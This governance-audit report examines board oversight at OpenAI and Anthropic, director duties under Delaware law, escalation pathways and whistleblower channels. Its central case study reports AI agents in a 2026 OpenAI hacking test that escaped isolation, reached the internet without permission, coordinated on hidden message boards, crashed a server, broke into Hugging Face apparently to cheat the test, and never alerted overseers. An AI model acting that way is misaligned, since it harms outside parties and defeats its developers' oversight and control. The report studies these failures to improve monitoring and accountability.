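The attack on Hugging Face in summer 2026 would be a good test case. According to Not For Private Gain, OpenAI's responders linked suspicious activity by AI agents to a test on 27 June and advised that there was no need to stop it. The agents crashed an internal server on 4 July, and testing resumed on 7 July. OpenAI told the public on 21 July. The auditor would add to this timeline the dates of any messages to the committee. The public doesn't know whether the committee received any before the attack,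 though OpenAI has said that the committee will oversee its investigation.

There is some evidence that the committee has used its powers. Kolter testified in May 2026 that it had twice formally requested a delay to a model, and that its questions before a final review had held up a release on many other occasions. He said there had been no pushback. His testimony is better evidence than a charter because he gave it under oath and described what the committee had done.

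Kolter's testimony, as Not For Private Gain quotes it, leaves out which models the committee delayed, for how long, and why. If management already expected the launches to slip, it had no reason to resist the committee's requests for delay. An auditor could check this by comparing the launch plan from the day before each request with the plan a week later. The committee's role in the September decision to withhold GPT-6.1 Astra is also unclear, because the company statement that CBS News quoted did not mention it.

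### Anthropic's trust and founders

Anthropic divides power over its board between a trust and its founders. The Long-Term Benefit Trust has places for five trustees and holds a special class of share that lets it appoint and remove four of the company's seven directors. Anthropic listed its shares on 19 November 2026, and Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) sets out who votes on what:

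| Share class | Holder | Votes |
|---|---|---|
| T | Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects and removes a majority of the directors; generally no other votes |
| F | A company owned by the seven founders | 50.1% of votes on general shareholder matters, including the election of the other directors |
| A | Public investors and others | One vote per share |
| E | Employees other than the founders | Certain limited matters |
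| N | Mainly business partners | None, unless the law requires it |

A majority of the seven founders directs the single F share, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’*. Any four founders who agree can therefore decide a shareholder vote that needs a simple majority, even if the other three founders and all the public investors disagree. They can't use those votes to remove the four directors the trust elects.

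The trust has no direct vote on a release and, as NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* points out, can't directly dismiss the chief executive. If the trustees learned that Anthropic was about to launch a model with the faulty filter, they could try to persuade the board to stop the launch. If that failed, they could replace some of the four directors and hope the new ones would stop it. They would have ten days to find, appoint and brief the new directors.

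The trust's majority on the board is also narrow. If the other three directors opposed the trust's four, all four would have to vote together to win. If one of the four were ill or recused, the vote would be three to three and the motion would fail. A tie would block a launch that needs the board's approval, but would let the launch proceed if management may launch unless the board objects. The auditor needs the company's internal rule to know which applies, because the prospectus is unclear.

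People disagree about how independent the trustees are. One argument for their independence is that Anthropic's rules bar them from having a financial interest in the company, so they don't gain from a higher share price. The company's outside lawyers, who drafted the arrangement, described it in *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023) as a way to fine-tune corporate governance so that AI develops responsibly.

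Kevin Frazier, the law-programme director at the University of Texas, told Stokel-Walker that the founders' role in choosing the first trustees could help preserve the mission or raise questions about the trustees' independence. He called the arrangement "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals". Yoshino and Lemos object that trustees serve one-year terms, that shareholders have little-understood powers to override the trust, and that the trust agreement was not public when they wrote in July 2026.

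The short terms matter less if the founders have no part in renewing them. Under the design Anthropic described, the trustees elect their own successors, so the other trustees would decide whether a trustee who annoyed the chief executive could stay. The override is a more serious weakness. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the filing as allowing the founders and employees together to overrule the trust. If he is right, the trust is strongest when the staff support it. An auditor should read the override clause, work out which groups could form the required majority, and ask whether anyone has ever threatened to use it.

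TIME reported that after Altman's reinstatement, Anthropic's general counsel assured worried clients and investors that the same thing could not happen there. The trust gives some directors authority from outside the company. But Anthropic's employees could also resign, and its investors and suppliers could apply pressure, so the directors' power to dismiss a popular chief executive might be no easier to use than it was at OpenAI.

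Mowshowitz also thinks the trust looks like a good governance body rather than an AI safety body. Its chair, Neil "Buddy" Shah, comes from global health, and Anthropic introduced Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar as an expert in law, governance and international affairs. Trustees may not need to understand a test of biological risk to choose directors, but at least one director needs to understand such a test.

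Safety oversight falls first to the board's safety and risk committee, whose two members are the head of Novartis and a former White House official. Running a drug company is useful experience, because regulators can refuse to approve a drug and bad trial results can end years of work. Neither member is an AI researcher, though, so the auditor should find out who helps them question the safety team's results and whether that adviser reports to management. With only two members, the committee has no majority if they disagree, and nobody to challenge one member if the other is away.

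Anthropic's management is also close to the board. Daniela Amodei, the company's president and the sister of its chief executive, Dario Amodei, chairs the board. She also sits on its nominating and governance committee, according to a Reuters report in The Standard. Nasdaq normally requires independent directors to do that committee's work, but it exempts companies that a single shareholder controls, and Anthropic qualifies because of the trust. The trust was meant to limit management's influence, but the exemption has let an executive help choose directors. This may do little harm if the committee has no say over the trust's four seats. The auditor can check that in the committee's charter and minutes.

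Outsiders know much less about how Anthropic's board has used its power, and there is no public testimony like Kolter's. Sarah Kreps of Cornell University said in Boston 25 News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* that the real test would come when public benefit "becomes costly". Anthropic is now listed, so an auditor can check how its share price reacted to a delayed model, and then whether the next board paper on delays differs from earlier ones.

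### What Delaware law requires of directors

OpenAI's company and Anthropic are both Delaware corporations, and Delaware law requires directors to oversee the business. This is called the Caremark duty, after a 1996 case about a health-care company accused of paying doctors for referrals. Directors must make a good-faith effort to set up a reasonable system for reporting the company's risks to the board. They can be liable if they set up no system at all or consciously ignore the one they have.

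It is very hard to hold directors liable for poor oversight. According to the article on Mondaq, they are liable only for a sustained or systematic failure of oversight, such as never trying to make sure that reports would reach them. Many companies' charters protect directors from paying damages for mere carelessness, so a claimant has to show disloyalty, which here means that the directors knew they were neglecting their duty or made no real attempt to carry it out.

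For years almost all such claims failed early. In *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019), Delaware's Supreme Court let one proceed. Three people had died after eating listeria-contaminated ice cream from Blue Bell Creameries. According to the complaint, the board had no food-safety committee and did not require managers to report to it on food safety, and its minutes showed no regular discussion of the subject. The company answered that it followed food-safety regulations and that managers briefed the board on operations. The court held that this was not enough, because Blue Bell made only ice cream and its directors had to make some effort of their own to monitor its safety.

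A lower Delaware court applied the same reasoning to Boeing in 2021, after two crashes of the 737 MAX had killed 346 people. Shareholders alleged that Boeing's board had no committee responsible for aircraft safety and relied on whatever management chose to report. They also alleged that the directors had treated the first crash mainly as a public relations problem. The court allowed claims that the board had no proper reporting system before the first crash and that it ignored the warning afterwards.

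In both cases the courts assumed the allegations were true and decided only that the lawsuits could continue. They did not find that any director was liable. Still, a court could reasonably treat dangerous models at an AI developer much as it treated ice cream at Blue Bell, so a board with no regular reports on them would be taking a legal risk. Above that minimum, the law and a governance audit can give very different answers:

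| What the board does | Likely result under Caremark | Result in a governance audit |
|---|---|---|
| Has no committee or regular reports on model safety | Serious risk of liability | Fails on information |
| Receives repeated warnings about the same filter and knowingly ignores them | Possible liability | Fails on use |
| Receives a quarterly summary written by the head of product and asks no questions | Probably none | Fails on information and use |
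| Reads the full report in time, debates it and wrongly decides to launch | Probably none | May pass, though the launch was a mistake |

Courts have good reasons to be lenient. Judges see a decision only after it has gone wrong, and they are poorly placed to say how many safety reports a board should have read. If one bad decision could cost directors their savings, few capable people would serve. An auditor can set a higher standard because the usual penalty for falling short is an unfavourable report.

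Who can sue also matters. Shareholders brought the Blue Bell and Boeing cases on behalf of the companies. The OpenAI Foundation has no shareholders, and Delaware's attorney general represents its beneficiaries, whom the Delaware Department of Justice describes as "all of humanity". If the foundation's safety committee stopped meeting, a public official would probably have to notice and decide to act.

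The rulings have also changed what auditors find in the minutes. The Blue Bell shareholder used the minutes to show that the board did not discuss food safety, so company lawyers now have good reason to make sure the minutes mention safety. A director who only wanted to stay out of court could probably do so with a standing safety item on each quarter's agenda. The auditor should check how long the board spent on the item and whether it covered what the safety team was most worried about that quarter.

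## How warning signs travel from staff to decision-makers

A safety team's worst worry usually passes through several people before it reaches a board paper, and any of them may soften, delay or drop it. In the invented release, the chief executive heard both sides within four days of the safety team's report, so the first part of the escalation pathway worked. But the board committee didn't hear of the fault until 16 days after the report, six days after the model's release. An auditor who asked only whether staff had escalated the concern would have been told, truthfully, that they had, and could have missed the delay in telling the board.

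It is more useful to check each link in the pathway separately:

| Link | Usual failure | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Someone notices | Nobody watches that part of the work, or someone has switched off the monitor | Plant a harmless signal and see whether anyone reports it |
| Someone records it | The warning stays in a chat thread or one person's memory | Pick worrying messages from chat and look for matching entries in the incident log |
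| Someone grades its severity | The grade depends on who is on duty, or only on the damage so far | Have two people grade the same old cases separately |
| It reaches an owner | Two teams each assume that the other is dealing with it | Ask for one name per case, and the time that person accepted it |
| A decider acts | The person on duty can't stop the work, or doesn't dare to | Compare the time of the alert with the time the work stopped, and run a drill |
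| The board hears | Management waits until it fully understands the problem | Compare the first message to the board with the deadline in the severity rules |
| Outsiders hear | The company decides that the matter is minor or unrelated | Compare the date of the notice with the date staff knew whom the incident affected |

An incident's severity grade determines who hears about it next and how fast. A rule to "escalate serious incidents" leaves the grading to the judgment of whoever is on duty. A better rule specifies something that person can see. For example, if an agent reaches the internet from a test that doesn't allow it, the case is level one even if the agent did no damage, and the person on duty must phone the head of security within 15 minutes. Rules based on damage overlook near misses, which can warn a company before any damage occurs. If two members of the on-call staff grade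 ten old cases and disagree on four, the grade of the next real case may depend on who is on duty.

Models also run at night and over weekends. Even if a rota names someone for every hour, that person may lack the system permissions to stop a run, or may think a manager has to approve it first. The auditor can check by ringing the number at three on a Sunday morning and asking. For a fuller test, the auditor can run a drill. With the consent of one or two senior people, the auditor plants a harmless warning sign, makes the usual decider unreachable, and times each step until the work stops. If everyone knows the date in advance, the drill mostly shows how staff perform when they are ready.

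For real incidents, the auditor needs the time of each step in the escalation, preferably from system logs, because people often fill in incident forms afterwards. As with legal reporting deadlines, the measured response time depends on when counting starts. A company that counts from when it opens an incident file can report a fast response to something its staff first saw weeks earlier.

### The Hugging Face incident

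In July 2026, during internal tests of hacking ability, AI agents that OpenAI meant to keep isolated worked together to break into the systems of Hugging Face, apparently to find ways of cheating on the test. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, published on 26 August, has enough dates in it to follow the warnings through the company. All times are in UTC:

| Date | Event | What OpenAI's staff knew or did |
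|---|---|---|
| About 26 May | Agents use an improvised message board and reach the internet | An internal team sees an agent using the board, and cases of forbidden internet access |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raises an alert about suspicious network activity | Responders trace it to a hacking test and the message board; on-call staff advise that the test need not stop |
| 4–5 July | Agents' activity puts an internal server out of action | Responders open a security incident on 5 July and take the server offline |
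| 7 July | Hacking tests resume on a rebuilt server | OpenAI approves the restart |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face | The report mentions no alert |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces that it has been the victim of an attack | OpenAI asks Hugging Face the next day, as a customer, whether the attack affected OpenAI's data |
| 19 July | A monitoring tool raises an alert at 12:03 | Responders begin to stop the tests at 17:37 |
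| 20 July | The two companies compare evidence | OpenAI connects its agents to the attack and tells Hugging Face |
| 21 July | OpenAI discloses its role publicly | |

The intervals between these events show where time was lost:

| From | To | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Internal team's sighting, about 26 May | Start of the intrusion, 11 July | About 46 days |
| Alert of 27 June | Start of the intrusion | 14 days |
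| Security incident opened, 5 July, 19:50 | First confirmed data from Hugging Face's servers, 11 July, 04:38 | 5 days 9 hours |
| First confirmed data from Hugging Face's servers | Alert of 19 July, 12:03 | 8 days 7 hours |
| Alert of 19 July | Responders begin to stop the tests | 5 hours 34 minutes |
| Hugging Face's announcement, 16 July | OpenAI connects its agents to the attack, 20 July | 4 days |
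| OpenAI makes the connection | Public disclosure, 21 July | 1 day |

OpenAI took the compromised server offline within a day of opening the security incident on 5 July, but about 40 days after the internal team's sighting.

OpenAI does not identify the team that noticed something in late May or say whether anyone recorded it. The warning may never have been recorded, or someone may have recorded it, given it a low grade and taken no further action. The incident log for that week would probably settle this.

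On 27 June the warning got further. Responders correctly identified what was happening, but the on-call staff then "advised that stopping the evaluation run was not required". It is unclear whom they advised, or whether they could have stopped the test themselves. Their advice may have seemed reasonable at the time, because agents in a hacking test are supposed to behave like hackers. In *OpenAI Offers Straight-Laced Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack*, Mowshowitz (2026) complains that OpenAI published essentially none of its employees' reasoning. Without it, outsiders can't tell whether the on-call staff lacked a severity rule, lacked authority or misjudged the case.

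The failure on 5 July was one of escalation. According to the technical report, an internal team had seen an agent using the message board in late May, and responders had identified the board on 27 June, but the leaders responsible for detecting and responding to incidents still did not know about it.

OpenAI's ordinary security process worked much better that week. The company told JFrog, the maker of the server software, about a vulnerability on 6 July, one day after opening the incident. Security staff know how to handle software vulnerabilities, but agents leaving each other notes was a new kind of problem. OpenAI concluded that such behaviour doesn't always fit the usual categories of safety or security incident. An auditor should therefore test the pathway with a case that fits no existing category and see which team takes it.

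The restart was a separate decision, and whoever approved it presumably did not know what the agents had been doing with the server. The first of the new test runs that outside investigators later studied began at about 21:00 on 7 July. By 00:06 on 8 July, about three hours later, agents had reached the internet again. Before a restart, the approver should get a list of every unresolved sighting involving the same system, including those that other teams have judged harmless.

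All three alerts, on 27 June, 5 July and 19 July, came on weekends. The last arrived just after five on Sunday morning in San Francisco, where OpenAI is based. In the five and a half hours before responders began to stop the tests, agents read 956 passwords, keys and other secrets stored on OpenAI's systems. The technical report doesn't describe the weekend rota, and the timing may be a coincidence, but an auditor would want to compare the responses to these alerts with responses to weekday alerts.

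A stop order also takes time to carry out. By 23 July, OpenAI had shut down all known work involving the model family mainly responsible, but it then found another version still in use and shut that down on 29 July. The auditor should record when someone gave the order and when the last run ended.

Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (2026) reports that, of about 1,200 agents, only a handful considered alerting OpenAI and none did.

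### Warnings that OpenAI calls unrelated

OpenAI treats the message board, the forbidden internet access and the takeover of its server as part of the background to the breach. During the weeks when agents were using the board and reaching the internet, OpenAI trained the model mainly responsible for the breach.

OpenAI treats some other events as separate. On 26 May, agents in a different research project used exposed Hugging Face credentials to write to the site. OpenAI has no evidence that this was connected to the July breach. *OpenAI says it could have reacted sooner to prevent AI hack*, by Metz and Stone, also reports this. OpenAI likewise considers the July attack on its own systems separate from the chain of events that led to Hugging Face. Yet its monitoring alert of 19 July concerned that attack, not the Hugging Face breach. While investigating the alert, responders found Hugging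 Face credentials, contacted Hugging Face and discovered that both companies were probably looking at the same incident.

"Unrelated" here means that one event didn't cause or assist the other. That test is sensible for reconstructing a breach but poor for deciding what to escalate. The agents' use of other people's credentials on Hugging Face in May was a warning about what agents might do there in July, even if no password or file passed between the two groups.

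The independent researcher Jonas Wiedermann-Moeller has since found evidence that agents took over two Hugging Face accounts from 13 May and used them to probe the site, according to Reuters' *OpenAI's rogue agents probed Hugging Face for weaknesses*. Researchers who reviewed the evidence said this seemed to go beyond what OpenAI had described in August, though they saw no evidence that the probing led to a breach. OpenAI replied that it had disclosed the 13 May event and had privately told Hugging Face about the newly reported activity.

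Another case concerned a German wiki that agents had turned into a message board in the spring. Seetharaman and Satter reported on 4 September, in *OpenAI agents hijacked German website in previously undisclosed AI breakout this spring*, that OpenAI officials had known about this for weeks and kept it quiet. Four people told them that efforts to widen the investigation had met resistance inside the company, including from legal advisers. OpenAI denied that its legal team had discouraged investigation, and said that the wiki was unrelated to Hugging Face and wouldn't have belonged in that report. The next day, OpenAI confirmed that its agents had used wiki sites in this way and said that such incidents needed more transparency, Satter reported.

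A narrow definition of "related" may be correct but still limit how many people hear about a problem. To test the definition, the auditor would ask who set the scope of the investigation, what they knew at the time, and who was responsible for the incidents they left out. By late September, OpenAI had started a wider review and notified third parties possibly affected by its models, according to Mint's *OpenAI pauses AI training, launches 'extensive' review after multiple rogue agent incidents*.

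### Where Reuters and OpenAI differ

Reuters published its own account of the July events a month before the technical report. Reuters' *OpenAI failed to detect rogue AI agent for days, sources say* (2026) relied on Hugging Face's co-founder Thomas Wolf and on unnamed people familiar with the investigation. OpenAI said it contained "several inaccuracies" but didn't specify them. The later report differs from it on these points:

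| Question | Reuters, July | OpenAI, August |
|---|---|---|
| When did agents start to get out? | They tried around 9 July | They had reached the internet by 8 July |
| What made OpenAI look? | Staff found clues in logs on 18–19 July, for reasons Reuters couldn't establish | A monitoring alert on 19 July |
| When did the companies first communicate about the hack? | On or around 20 July | 17 July, when OpenAI enquired as a customer |

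Willison's (2026) summary of OpenAI's conference presentation, *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, gives a third date for the first contact, 16 July. These differences are small, and Reuters' sources may not have counted a customer's enquiry as contact about the hack. More importantly, the two accounts agree that OpenAI recognised its own role only after Hugging Face had announced the attack.

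OpenAI's first public statement gave a slightly different impression. In a passage about the break-in at Hugging Face, OpenAI (2026) wrote on 21 July that its security team had "discovered this anomalous activity internally". According to its August account, the internal alert was about other activity, and the connection to the break-in emerged when the companies compared evidence.

One of Reuters' sources also said that monitoring systems had been disconnected in some earlier tests, but Reuters could not establish a link to the breach. An auditor could check the claim against the monitors' logs, where gaps would show when they were off.

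### What the outside investigators could see

OpenAI invited METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety research organisation, to study the agents' behaviour. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt spent six days at OpenAI's offices, spoke to nine researchers and examined about 1,300 records of individual agents' work. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), found that roughly 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 had taken part in the attack. METR took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models, worth about $400,000. The investigators relied heavily on those models to read the records, and warned that the models made mistakes.

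The investigation covers OpenAI as an organisation only in passing. OpenAI set the period as 26 June to 13 July, but nearly all the material dated from 7 July or later. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) describes the scope as only the last seven days. The 27 June decision not to stop the test fell within the formal dates, but the seven agreed questions concerned the models, their instructions, their behaviour and the test itself, so nobody asked the investigators to find out why the on-call staff made that decision. OpenAI's own investigation and its planned repairs were also out of scope.

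The investigators wrote that OpenAI "gave approval" on 7 July to restart its experiments, which confirms that there was a decision that an audit could examine, but they didn't name the approver. Several OpenAI researchers also told them that the models had tended to set up unauthorised message boards since at least May. The researchers said this after OpenAI had begun to investigate, so it doesn't show that they knew about the tendency in May.

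Neither report shows when the board learned of the problem. OpenAI's technical report describes regular reports to executive leadership during the response and mentions board-level oversight by the Safety and Security Committee, but gives no date for either. The best clue is OpenAI's statement of 21 July that it was regularly briefing the committee on the new restrictions. If the committee first heard on 20 July, management told it on the same day that management understood what had happened, but 23 days after the on-call staff let the test continue. If the committee heard in June, its members would have to explain what they did about it.

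The date may still emerge, since Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that Alabama's attorney general has subpoenaed OpenAI and that other states have asked it to preserve internal documents. Staff can also write to the committee directly, as three safety researchers did in October after OpenAI dismissed them, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026). OpenAI denied dismissing them for raising safety concerns.

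### What OpenAI changed

In a technical report published on 26 August, OpenAI wrote that with hindsight some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response". In a blog post the same day, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), it wrote "should have" instead. The second wording is more useful to an auditor because it implies that the company fell short of some standard, and the auditor can ask which one. In the blog post, OpenAI also identified weaknesses in how it responded to and escalated early warnings as a contributing cause.

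The changes address most of the links. OpenAI is extending automated monitoring of its models' reasoning and actions to training and testing. This monitoring had not covered the tests involved in the breach. OpenAI is also writing severity rules for specific behaviours, such as attempts to get around a boundary or unauthorised coordination between agents. It plans to specify which teams must respond and who can pause an activity, isolate a system, notify affected parties or approve a restart. Much of this was still in development in August, so an auditor would need the finished rules and the date they took effect.

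OpenAI aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of its monitoring detecting something worrying. The most severe alerts page someone at any hour, and the 30-minute pause rule described earlier then applies. If both steps take the full time, the pause comes an hour after detection, but on 19 July it took more than five hours. OpenAI is also working on a system that would stop a test automatically if nobody answers the page.

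It is less clear that the 30-minute rule would have changed the outcome on 27 June. The rule allows an activity to continue if the teams conclusively establish that the alert is a "false positive". The responders in June attributed their alert to a hacking test, and someone on duty could easily treat an alert with a known cause as a false one. The auditor should show the June alert to several on-call staff, without the date, and ask what the new rule requires. If some would let the test continue, OpenAI needs to define "false positive" more tightly.

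The first links do seem to work faster now: in the September escape described earlier, a person was reviewing the alert within minutes.

### When everything is urgent

A company that missed a warning will be tempted to escalate everything. Suppose it runs 10,000 agent tests a day, one of them dangerous, and its monitor flags 99% of dangerous tests and 1% of harmless ones. The monitor will produce about 100 false alarms a day and, on most days, one real alert. If each false alarm takes half an hour to rule out, staff will spend 50 hours a day on them, or about six full shifts. They will also learn that almost all alerts are false.

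A stricter setting might flag only 0.1% of harmless tests but catch 80% of dangerous ones. Staff would face about ten false alarms a day and miss one dangerous test every five days on average. The better setting depends on how bad a missed case could be and how many people are available to check alerts. People familiar with OpenAI's practices told Reuters that employees there sometimes struggled to keep up with the volume of data from simultaneous tests.

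Pausing also costs money. If a pause costs C and would prevent a loss of L that has probability p, it is worth pausing when p is greater than C/L. With a pause that costs $200,000 and a possible loss of $20 million, the company should pause whenever the chance of the loss exceeds 1%. But if only $2 million of the loss would fall on the company and the rest on outsiders, a manager who counts only the company's share would wait until the chance reached 10%. Much of the damage in July fell on Hugging Face, which had no say in whether the test should continue. The severity rules should therefore count harm to outsiders in full.

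Senior people can be overloaded too. A chief executive who receives 40 alerts a day can't give any of them much thought and may miss an important one. Developers can reduce this load by letting on-call staff pause a test on their own authority and sending only the restart decision upwards, since most pauses will be short. The auditor can count how many alerts reached each level in a month and how many led to a decision there. If the head of security received 300 alerts and made a decision on four, staff probably copied them in on the rest just to be safe.

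OpenAI's best argument for its new monitoring is its finding that the current system, had it been running in July, would have paged the security team more than a day before the breach. That is encouraging, but it also calls for some caution, because OpenAI had used its knowledge of the incident to make its monitors better at spotting this kind of behaviour. They may do worse on the next incident if it looks different. Paging staff also doesn't guarantee that anyone will pause the activity. The alert of 27 June reached staff two weeks before the breach, and the breach still happened.

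Auditors have the same problem with hindsight, because they know which alert came before a disaster. To judge the on-call staff fairly, an auditor could collect the June alerts that looked similar, remove the dates and outcomes, and ask experienced responders from outside the company to grade them. If most would have stopped the test on the information available that day, the decision was poor. If few would have, the fault lies more with the rules or with what the staff had been told, since they may never have heard about the May sighting.

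The warning sign in May was easier to recognize without hindsight. OpenAI had already forbidden the internet access that its internal team saw, so the team didn't need to foresee an attack on another company to know that something had gone wrong.

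## Reporting channels for staff who disagree or fear retaliation

Severity rules and rotas help only if the people who receive a warning are willing to pass it on. Suppose a tester at the invented company believes that the head of safety understated the filter's failures at the release meeting. If she complains to him, he will be judging a complaint about himself. She could go to the chief executive instead, but her complaint could delay a launch that the chief executive wants. The tester needs to be able to report her concern to someone who answers to neither of them.

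A warning can also reach the top and have no effect. *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’* (Constantin, 2026) describes a letter that 20 House Democrats sent to Sam Altman in October. According to the letter, two OpenAI employees warned executives months before the Hugging Face breach that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models in testing. The executives replied that the tests had to move fast so that the models could ship on time. The lawmakers took this from The New York Times, and complained that OpenAI had left the warnings out of its reply to an earlier letter. If the account is right, the employees reached people with authority who also had a launch date to meet.

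Staff usually raise problems internally first. *Call on AI companies publish your whistleblowing policies* cites data from the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which pays awards for useful tips. Three-quarters of the people who received an award had first tried to address the problem inside their organisation.

### The channel California requires

SB 53 requires large developers to provide "a reasonable internal process" for anonymous reports. The rules in this table come from the statute, which AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025) reproduces. Most of the weaknesses come from the Institute for Law & AI's legal analysis, *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*.

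| Question | Rule | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Who may report? | "Covered employees", who are responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents | A company could read this narrowly, and contractors don't count |
| About what? | A specific and substantial danger to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk, or a violation of the law's rules for developers | The threshold for catastrophic risk is high |
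| How sure must they be? | They must believe in good faith that their information indicates such a danger or violation | Protection from retaliation requires "reasonable cause", a stricter test |
| Can they stay anonymous? | Yes | The law doesn't expressly forbid the company to look for them |
| What do they hear back? | A monthly update on the investigation and the company's response | The law doesn't set a deadline for finishing the investigation |
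| Who else hears? | Officers and directors, at least once a quarter, except any whom the report accuses | The launch may come first |

SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or causing more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also contribute by giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, by carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or by escaping its developer's or user's control. The tester could hardly calculate whether the faulty filter meets that standard. She could much more easily report that the model went live without the required signature, because a large developer that breaks its own safety framework also violates SB 53.

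The quarterly report has gaps too. If a tester reported a fault, a head of product whose bonus depends on the launch would receive the report, as an officer of the company, unless the tester had accused him of wrongdoing. If she reported the fault ten days before the launch, the company could comply without telling the directors until after the release.

The law protects covered employees from retaliation if they take such a concern to the state's attorney general, a federal authority, someone with authority over them, or another covered employee who can investigate or correct the problem. Companies may not use contracts to prevent these disclosures. An employee who sues over a dismissal, for example, must show that the report probably contributed to it. The company must then prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed the person anyway for legitimate reasons. Putting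 this burden on the company helps the employee a good deal, because the company holds most of the records.

Employees outside the covered group can still rely on California's general whistleblower law if they report a violation of SB 53, but not if they report a danger that breaks no law. Contractors get neither protection, although developers often use them to attack models in safety tests. According to a California State Assembly analysis, an amendment removed contractors from the bill. The Institute for Law & AI doubts that the state's maximum fine for retaliation, $10,000, would deter a large developer, though a successful lawsuit could cost more.

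### The European rules

The European Union's whistleblower directive protects a wider group of people. The European appendix to OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) lists contractors, suppliers, former employees, job applicants, shareholders and people who help someone report. A contractor who tests models for OpenAI in Ireland may therefore have protection that one in San Francisco lacks.

The appendix covers reports of potential breaches of EU law, even when it is uncertain how the law applies. It suits a complaint that OpenAI has broken the AI Act better than a complaint that a lawful release is dangerous. SB 53 might cover the second complaint.

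SB 53 and European law differ most on going public. SB 53 doesn't expressly protect an employee who speaks to a journalist, even about an imminent danger. European law may protect someone who does so after the company or an authority has failed to act in time. It may also protect someone who reasonably believes that there is an imminent or manifest danger to the public interest, or that an official report would lead to retaliation or the destruction of evidence.

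### What OpenAI and Anthropic promise

Companies' own policies can go further than the law. In the Future of Life Institute survey *Indicator Whistleblowing policies* (November 2025), OpenAI cited a public whistleblowing policy. OpenAI revised the policy in January 2026, and it now has separate procedures for misconduct and for AI safety concerns. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (version effective July 2026) includes a procedure for reporting possible breaches of that policy.

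| | OpenAI, misconduct | OpenAI, AI safety concern | Anthropic, breach of its safety framework |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who receives it | A manager, Compliance, HR, Legal or an anonymous Integrity Line, among others | Colleagues in normal discussions, or Compliance or the Integrity Line at any time | A choice of recipients, including the Responsible Scaling Officer and an executive who doesn't report to that officer |
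| What follows | A check for conflicts of interest, then an investigation if the allegation is credible | A review by Compliance and experts, which is not a formal investigation | A prompt investigation with documented findings |
| When the reporter hears | Acknowledgement within two business days, as a target, and normally an update within 30 days | When the review ends | Not stated |
| When directors hear | The audit committee may hear of serious allegations | The Safety and Security Committee hears "as appropriate" | Every quarter, and promptly if the company confirms a breach with a material safety risk |

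At OpenAI, the same event could fit either the safety procedure or the misconduct procedure. The policy gives "Noncompliance with the Preparedness Framework" as an example of a safety concern, but counts an intentional violation of a safety policy as misconduct. Someone therefore has to judge intent before any investigation, and that judgement affects whether there is one. Auditors should check who sorts the reports and how often suspected breaches are handled under the safety procedure.

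The safety review mainly checks whether the right people are making the decision with enough information. If the tester used it, Compliance could close the case after confirming that the chief executive had heard both sides. That is a sensible limit for a compliance team that can't rerun biological tests. But an employee who thinks the right person has made a terrible decision may get no further unless Compliance chooses to send the case to senior leadership, the Safety Advisory Group or the board's committee. The public text also includes no commitment to the monthly updates that SB 53 requires, so an auditor should check whether covered employees get them.

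Anthropic's procedure gives the board more information because directors hear about every report, even if the company finds no breach. If a report concerns the Responsible Scaling Officer's conduct, at least one recipient must be a board member. The procedure has no matching rule for a report about the chief executive. The executive who receives that report might work for the chief executive, so an auditor should ask where it would go.

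The procedure also covers only breaches of the framework, so an employee who thinks the framework is too weak has to raise that elsewhere. Staff can only report what they can see. Anthropic used to share its full risk reports with all staff who had regular clearance, but since July it has promised the unredacted version only to a group of at least 200 employees. Others with regular clearance get a lightly redacted one. Anthropic says it made the change because some of the information is sensitive and the company has grown.

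In *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026), the AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), which campaigns for companies to publish their reporting policies, called OpenAI's written policy the most comprehensive among frontier developers. AIWI also welcomed Anthropic's promise to verify compliance with its own policy through internal and external reviews, but had no details of what those reviews would measure.

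### The exit agreements of 2024

These policies followed a dispute over what departing staff could say. In 2024, the OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo refused to sign a lifelong promise not to disparage the company, although refusing put nearly $2 million of his vested shares at risk. OpenAI backed down after press coverage (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026, *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*). That June, Kokotajlo and 12 other current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter complaining that confidentiality agreements stopped them from voicing concerns. Ordinary whistleblower laws were little help because many of the risks they feared were not illegal.

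In July 2024, whistleblowers wrote to the SEC about OpenAI's employment, severance and confidentiality agreements. They alleged that the agreements could penalise staff for raising concerns with federal regulators and made staff give up their right to whistleblower awards, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Whistleblowers*.

Much has changed since then. OpenAI's policy now states that staff may go to an outside authority, including Congress, without informing the company first. SB 53 bars developers from using contracts to stop covered employees from making protected reports. Anthropic has promised not to impose non-disparagement clauses that could discourage staff from raising safety concerns publicly, and not to stop anyone from disclosing that such a clause exists.

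OpenAI (2026) still prohibits current and former employees from revealing trade secrets, except in legally protected disclosures. A former employee may be unsure whether warning about a model's abilities would reveal a trade secret. The auditor should read a sample of exit agreements signed in the past year, because managers may still be using an old template.

### Testing a channel

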